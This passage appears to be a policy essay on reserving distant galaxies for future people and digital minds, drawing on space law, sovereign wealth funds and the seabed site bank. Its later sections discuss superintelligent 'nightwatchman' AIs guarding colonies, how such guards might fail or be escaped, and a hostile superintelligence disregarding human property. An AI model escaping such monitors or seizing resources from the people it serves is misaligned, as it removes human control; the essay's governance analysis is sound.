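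In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gives the loss from delay in absolute numbers, which makes it sound much worse. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, with perhaps 10¹³ stars. About 10³⁸ potential digital lives are lost for each century that nobody uses those stars. If only biological humans count, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

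Yet Bostrom concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of one billion years is ten million. He therefore thinks lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, holding a tranche back for 1,000 years is worth the physical loss if it raises the chance that the tranche is used well by even one in a million.

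Bostrom adds that someone with a person-affecting view has more reason to hurry, because people alive now might die before they benefit. A reserve largely avoids this problem, since living people can have their own share immediately.

Very long delays would lose more of the endowment. Suppose the AI 2040 schedule continues, with each release date ten times later than the last, and nobody settles the reserve in the meantime. By Ord's figures, the whole schedule would lose about 10% of the endowment, nearly all of it because the last two tenths would wait one billion and ten billion years. If the planners released both after 100 million years instead, the total loss would fall to about 0.6%.

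A less obvious drawback of releasing space in shells is that it opens nearby space first and holds back the distant galaxies, which are the ones the expansion of the universe carries out of reach. Suppose each shell is 1,000 light-years thick when it opens, and each round of competition takes 10,000 years. Settlement could then advance at only a tenth of the speed of light, and by Ord's reasoning it would only ever reach a thousandth of the volume that light could. Planners worried about the expansion of the universe would instead reserve the nearby galaxies while founders left for the far ones. Founders might reasonably object to this plan, which would give newcomers all the places close to home.

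Waiting could even benefit digital minds, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy might allow a trillion times as much computation as it does today. He calls this an upper bound, because there may be no hardware that works reliably in such cold. Anyone hoping to exploit this would still have to send probes early, before the fuel was out of reach.

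All these figures are based on the standard cosmological model's prediction that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. If it doesn't, far fewer galaxies may move out of reach, making the loss from waiting even smaller.

### Settling a galaxy without giving it away

Planners can avoid most of the physical loss by separating ownership from use. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea already does this for the deep seabed. Nobody can own any part of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, but a mining company owns the minerals it brings up, because "title to minerals shall pass upon recovery".

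A trust could likewise keep ownership of a galaxy and send a probe there before the galaxy drifts out of reach. Operators would lease the stars and pay the trust a share of what they produced. The trust would keep control of the galaxy, little starlight would be wasted, and the operators would be there to notice intruders.

Leasing out starlight would also use up relatively little of a reserve's energy. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as energy. If engineers ever learn to capture that energy, operators could use a star's light for its whole life and leave about 98% of the usable energy for newcomers.

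However, the trust could not bring most of the proceeds home. A probe that travels more than halfway to the limit of reach can never send anything back, not even a message. Only about two billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are close enough for a return signal, so in the other 90% the trust could pay only people who lived there or nearby. After about 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will have lost contact with each other. These limits make it physically impossible for a single fund to share income equally among newcomers everywhere.

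The trustees would also have to decide what to save. Money is worth only what people will still sell for it, so the trustees would need to store fuel, machines or knowledge. If they spent the rent on things that the operators' children enjoyed, a claimant born 900 years later might inherit very little.

The operators are a risk too. After a thousand years, an operator who has built cities around a star will not want to hand it to strangers, and the strangers may not want to evict ten billion people. Squatters on American public land were in a similar position in the early nineteenth century. The Preemption Act of 1841 let them buy up to 160 acres at $1.25 an acre before the land went to public sale.

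The US government also broke up land it had reserved for particular people. In 1887 Congress began dividing Native American reservations into family plots and selling what it called the surplus. Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres that year to about 48 million in 1934. Settlers could vote for the members of Congress who made these decisions, while many Native Americans did not become citizens until 1924. People and digital minds that do not yet exist could not vote to protect their reserve either.

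### Oil, phosphate and the seabed

Several governments have set up funds to turn a resource that runs out into lasting wealth. The people who control such a fund can always spend it on themselves, and the founders would face the same temptation.

| Reserve | Main protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund, first deposit in 1996 | A guideline to spend only the expected real return, now 3% a year | About $2 trillion, or $350,000 per Norwegian |
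| Alaska Permanent Fund, created in 1976 | A constitutional ban on spending the principal | More than $80 billion, but politicians have cut the dividend |
| Nauru's phosphate trust, largest around 1990 | Trustees with little outside scrutiny | Fell from about A$1.3 billion to A$138 million by 2002 |
| Reserved seabed sites, under a 1982 convention | An international authority that allocates the sites | Countries explore some of them, with no mining income so far |

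Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the largest. A political guideline limits how much of it is spent each year. A majority in parliament could spend far more, but governments have mostly followed the guideline. It helps that the permitted withdrawals pay for a substantial part of public spending, so the living benefit too.

Alaska gave its citizens a more direct reason to protect their fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into it, and since 1982 residents have received a yearly dividend from the earnings. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using those earnings to pay for government. But the state constitution protects only the principal. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he could. The principal, from which later Alaskans will benefit, remained in place.

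Alaska also tried to favour people who had arrived early. Its original plan would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982, and the state paid everyone the same amount instead. If a treaty gave founders a larger share of each later tranche, it would take a similar court to stop them, and the founders would probably appoint its judges.

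Phosphate mining once made Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, one of the richest countries per person. The country's trust fund bought hotels and a Melbourne office tower, and invested in a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. The government also borrowed against the trust's assets, and creditors eventually took many of them. By then most of the phosphate was gone too, so the next generation inherited little of either. In 2015 Nauru set up another fund and gave foreign donors a part in running it.

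A trust that sold its galaxies would be even more exposed to bad investments than Nauru was. Norway can exchange its oil for shares in thousands of companies in other countries, and lose little if a few of them fail. But if planners sold the entire endowment, there would be nothing outside it to buy. They could protect against a bad investment only by leaving plenty of galaxies alone.

The seabed areas are a closer match, because their planners reserved the resource itself for countries that could not yet use it. When a mining company or rich country applies to explore the deep seabed, it usually has to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then chooses which half to reserve. The applicant has good reason to divide the area fairly, because it doesn't know which half it will keep. The Authority's *Current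 status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024) explains that the reserved halves go into a "site bank" for developing countries and for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is supposed to run.

This method would suit galaxies well. A founder who wanted one could propose two of similar value, and the trust would pick one for newcomers. Nobody would have to work out in advance what fraction of the universe's energy was fair, although using the rule means assuming that half is.

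The site bank's rules on who counts as a beneficiary have worked less well. Companies from China and from Singapore, one of the world's richest countries per person, have obtained exploration contracts for reserved areas. Nauru sponsors another contractor, whose Canadian parent, The Metals Company, went outside the Authority's system in 2025 and applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the convention. A reserve for future digital minds could have the same two weaknesses if powerful parties qualified as claimants and a power outside the treaty ignored the reserve.

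The site bank's protection can also lapse. Under a 1994 agreement, if the Enterprise has not applied to use a reserved site within 15 years, the contractor who gave it up can apply for it but must offer the Enterprise a joint venture. The 15-year period does not begin until the Enterprise operates independently. In a reserve for future generations and digital minds, such a clause could return every reserved galaxy to the founders before any of the intended claimants existed.

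Those for whom a site is kept may also not benefit from it. In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet (2026) find it uncertain whether the Authority's proposals for sharing future revenue would deliver the real benefits the convention promises, especially for developing countries.

None of these reserves is much more than 50 years old, so they offer little evidence about what could last a thousand years. They do suggest that a reserve is safer when living people receive a modest income from it and can't easily withdraw the capital.

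### Who may claim a galaxy under present law?

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, using a place, occupying it or any other means. The treaty has 118 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space. It declares that space activities should benefit all countries but does not mention future generations.

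Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty bans only states from owning territory or bans everyone, according to *Star Wars*, an article from the British think tank Common Wealth. They also disagree about whether a company can own material it removes from an asteroid. The 2015 American law allows American citizens and companies to own such material, and 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes similar laws in Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates.

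The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space, also treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. They had 60 signatories by January 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026), though Russia and China have not signed. An article from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, objects that extracting resources requires some right of ownership or a licence to them. If companies may keep whatever they remove, the ban on owning territory would do little for newcomers, because a founder who couldn't own a star could still take it apart and own the pieces.

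The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes much further, calling the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and forbidding anyone, including private companies, to own resources that are still in place. It also requires "due regard" for the interests of present and future generations, so it comes closer than any other space treaty to recognising later claimants. But it applies only within the Solar System, and only 17 countries belong to it, none of which has launched its own astronauts.

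Even countries that accept these treaties can interpret them very freely. When Colombia ratified the Outer Space Treaty, it attached a statement claiming part of the orbit above the equator, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*. Any party can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, too little time for a probe to cover much of the distance to the nearest star.

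A stronger agreement may be easiest to reach while other galaxies still seem irrelevant. As 80,000 Hours points out, governments care less than humanity as a whole about gains in the very distant future, so they might give up claims to other galaxies as a gesture of cooperation that sacrifices little they value. Forethought's essay on improving the future proposes a clause in new space laws that would make any claim beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement. Signatories would find this promise harder to keep once they had ships they could use to break it.

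One country might also be able to break the reserve long before the others could. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country might use that lead to shut rivals out of space. A country that controls nearly every launch could police a reserve for everyone or take it for itself.

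### A guard on every probe

Nobody on Earth could stop settlers from occupying a reserved galaxy once they were well on their way. If they landed in Andromeda, the news would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a response would take at least as long to get back.

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal of August 2026 is meant to prevent the launch instead. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founded. It would monitor large industrial sites and the building of new AI systems. If colonists prepared a probe to seize somebody else's stars, the nightwatchman would stop them, and any probe it allowed to leave would have to carry another nightwatchman.

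The idea comes from a passing suggestion in AI 2040's space supplement, which concerns resources that belong to someone. A reserve without an owner might not be covered, so planners would have to list it as forbidden territory or give the title to a trust. The reserve would also be empty, with no nightwatchmen. If one colony escaped its own nightwatchman, its probes could spread unopposed from star to star through the reserve. To prevent this, planners would have to station nightwatchmen there, which means partly settling the reserve.

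Forethought's writers call the proposal a "lock-in event". If its rules were too broad and hard to change, they could prevent moral progress for as long as the nightwatchmen lasted. If the rules were too narrow or too easy to change, people would find ways around them or alter them for their own benefit. The proposal would let legitimate authorities update the rules, for example after a vote by everyone. This is a serious weakness for a reserve, because the people who can vote before newcomers arrive are the ones who would gain by opening it.

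The writers also worry that identical nightwatchmen might share a fault and all fail at once. Using different designs would avoid that, but the more designs there are, the more likely it is that at least one is flawed. If each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred had one.

Forethought's writers take that possibility very seriously because they also want to stop any colony from destroying the universe, which a single failure might allow. For protecting a reserve, several guard designs seem clearly better than one. If a hundred bad guards were scattered among ten thousand good ones, newcomers might lose some galaxies, but if every guard had a fault, they could lose everything. This assumes the good guards can contain colonies that the bad ones let through.

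The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had occupied every reachable star system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. But a galaxy set aside for later inhabitants would still need protection from its early ones. Forethought's writers would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code, and nobody can give such guarantees about a superintelligent system today.

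### Rules that expire

Jefferson thought laws should expire after 19 years, which would rule out a code that could bind people forever. He chose 19 years because mortality tables suggested that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by about then. He thought that keeping a law in effect after that was rule by force.

James Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements behind, and that people who enjoy them can fairly inherit some of the obligations too. He also worried that nobody would invest in property if the laws protecting it kept expiring. Both points apply to a reserve. Newcomers who inherited a well-kept galaxy might owe something to those who came after them, and a trust could not plan a thousand years ahead if its powers ended every 19 years.

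Jefferson's calculation would give a very different result if people stopped ageing. If medicine kept half of the founders alive for 700,000 years and few people were born, a law could last that long without losing its original majority. But if someone made a trillion copies of herself overnight, most people would never have agreed to the law. Whether the copies were entitled to abolish it would depend on whether they had independent minds.

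In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill makes a more practical case for expiry. He recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. For digital minds that think much faster than humans, the law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founding agreements were explicitly temporary, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for a permanent version began after five years, and that version took effect four years later.

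MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are especially attractive where we don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on the use of space and the rights of AI systems. But their effect depends on what happens when they lapse. If founders held their galaxies on 1,000-year leases, the galaxies would return to the reserve when the leases expired. If the reserve's protection expired instead, whoever had the fastest ships would take it.

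Planners could therefore let private claims lapse by default and keep the reserve closed unless a later body voted to open it. This would protect newcomers if nobody acted, but not if a determined majority of founders voted to open the reserve. Requiring a supermajority, or two votes a century apart, would make that harder. But if the founders all expected to live for a million years, they could easily wait for the second vote.

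A rule strong enough to stop the founders would also stop the people it was meant to help. Suppose the treaty closes a galaxy for 10,000 years, and in year 1,000 a billion newcomers with nowhere to live ask to settle there. A nightwatchman that followed its instructions would turn them away to protect claimants who did not yet exist. If it could make an exception for them, founders would start creating homeless newcomers to get the same exception.

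Letting newcomers, but not founders, change the rules would solve part of this problem. It would still favour the earliest newcomers, who could open the whole reserve and leave nothing for people born later. The planners could limit each generation to a fraction of what remained, but later people would not have agreed to that rule either.

Some ways of binding later people are easier to justify than others. A rule against using up a galaxy leaves them the choice of what to do with it, which a rule prescribing what kind of society may live there would take away. Physically consuming the galaxy binds them most, because they cannot restore the fuel its stars have lost. Someone who shares Jefferson's worry could accept a temporary ban on consuming the reserve and still reject a permanent constitution for everyone who might live in it.

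### Would any of these titles survive superintelligence?

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* acknowledges that some people think property rights will not survive the arrival of advanced AI. If they are right, nobody will enforce the documents that founders and future claimants are arguing over.

They argue that property depends on power. A title deed is an entry in a government database, and it protects an owner only because a government will use force on her behalf. The Aztecs owned plenty of gold, but that didn't stop Spanish soldiers with better weapons from taking it. A superintelligent AI that did not share human goals would have even less reason to respect a human trust. Rival AI systems might respect each other's property to avoid a war, as states often respect borders, without respecting ours.

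Even a benevolent superintelligence might not leave existing property alone. If it cared about everyone, it might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

The opposing view is that money and property titles could survive the transition to superintelligent AI. Companies are training AI systems to obey the law and follow published rules of conduct, and may continue to do so as the systems become more capable. The people in charge would have large investments in the existing system, and a rapid transition might leave nobody time to replace it. This view is plausible if the training works, but methods developed for much weaker systems may not work on superintelligent ones.

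People could also lose their galaxies even if property rights in general survived. By one rough estimate, everything people own today is worth about $500 trillion, or $25,000 for each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. If founders bought galaxies at that price, a government 1,000 years later might well declare the sale unfair and reverse it. People who expect to be cheated have less reason to respect the first division, so a generous reserve might make the founders' own titles more secure.

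These doubts apply at least as much to dividing everything now as to reserving some of it. A hostile AI would ignore a founder's legal title as readily as a trust's. A benevolent AI that wanted to redistribute resources could do more for newcomers if large parts of the universe were still unused. Planners who doubt that their treaty will last therefore have a reason to rely less on legal titles and more on leaving matter and energy intact, since a later civilisation could use them under any legal system.
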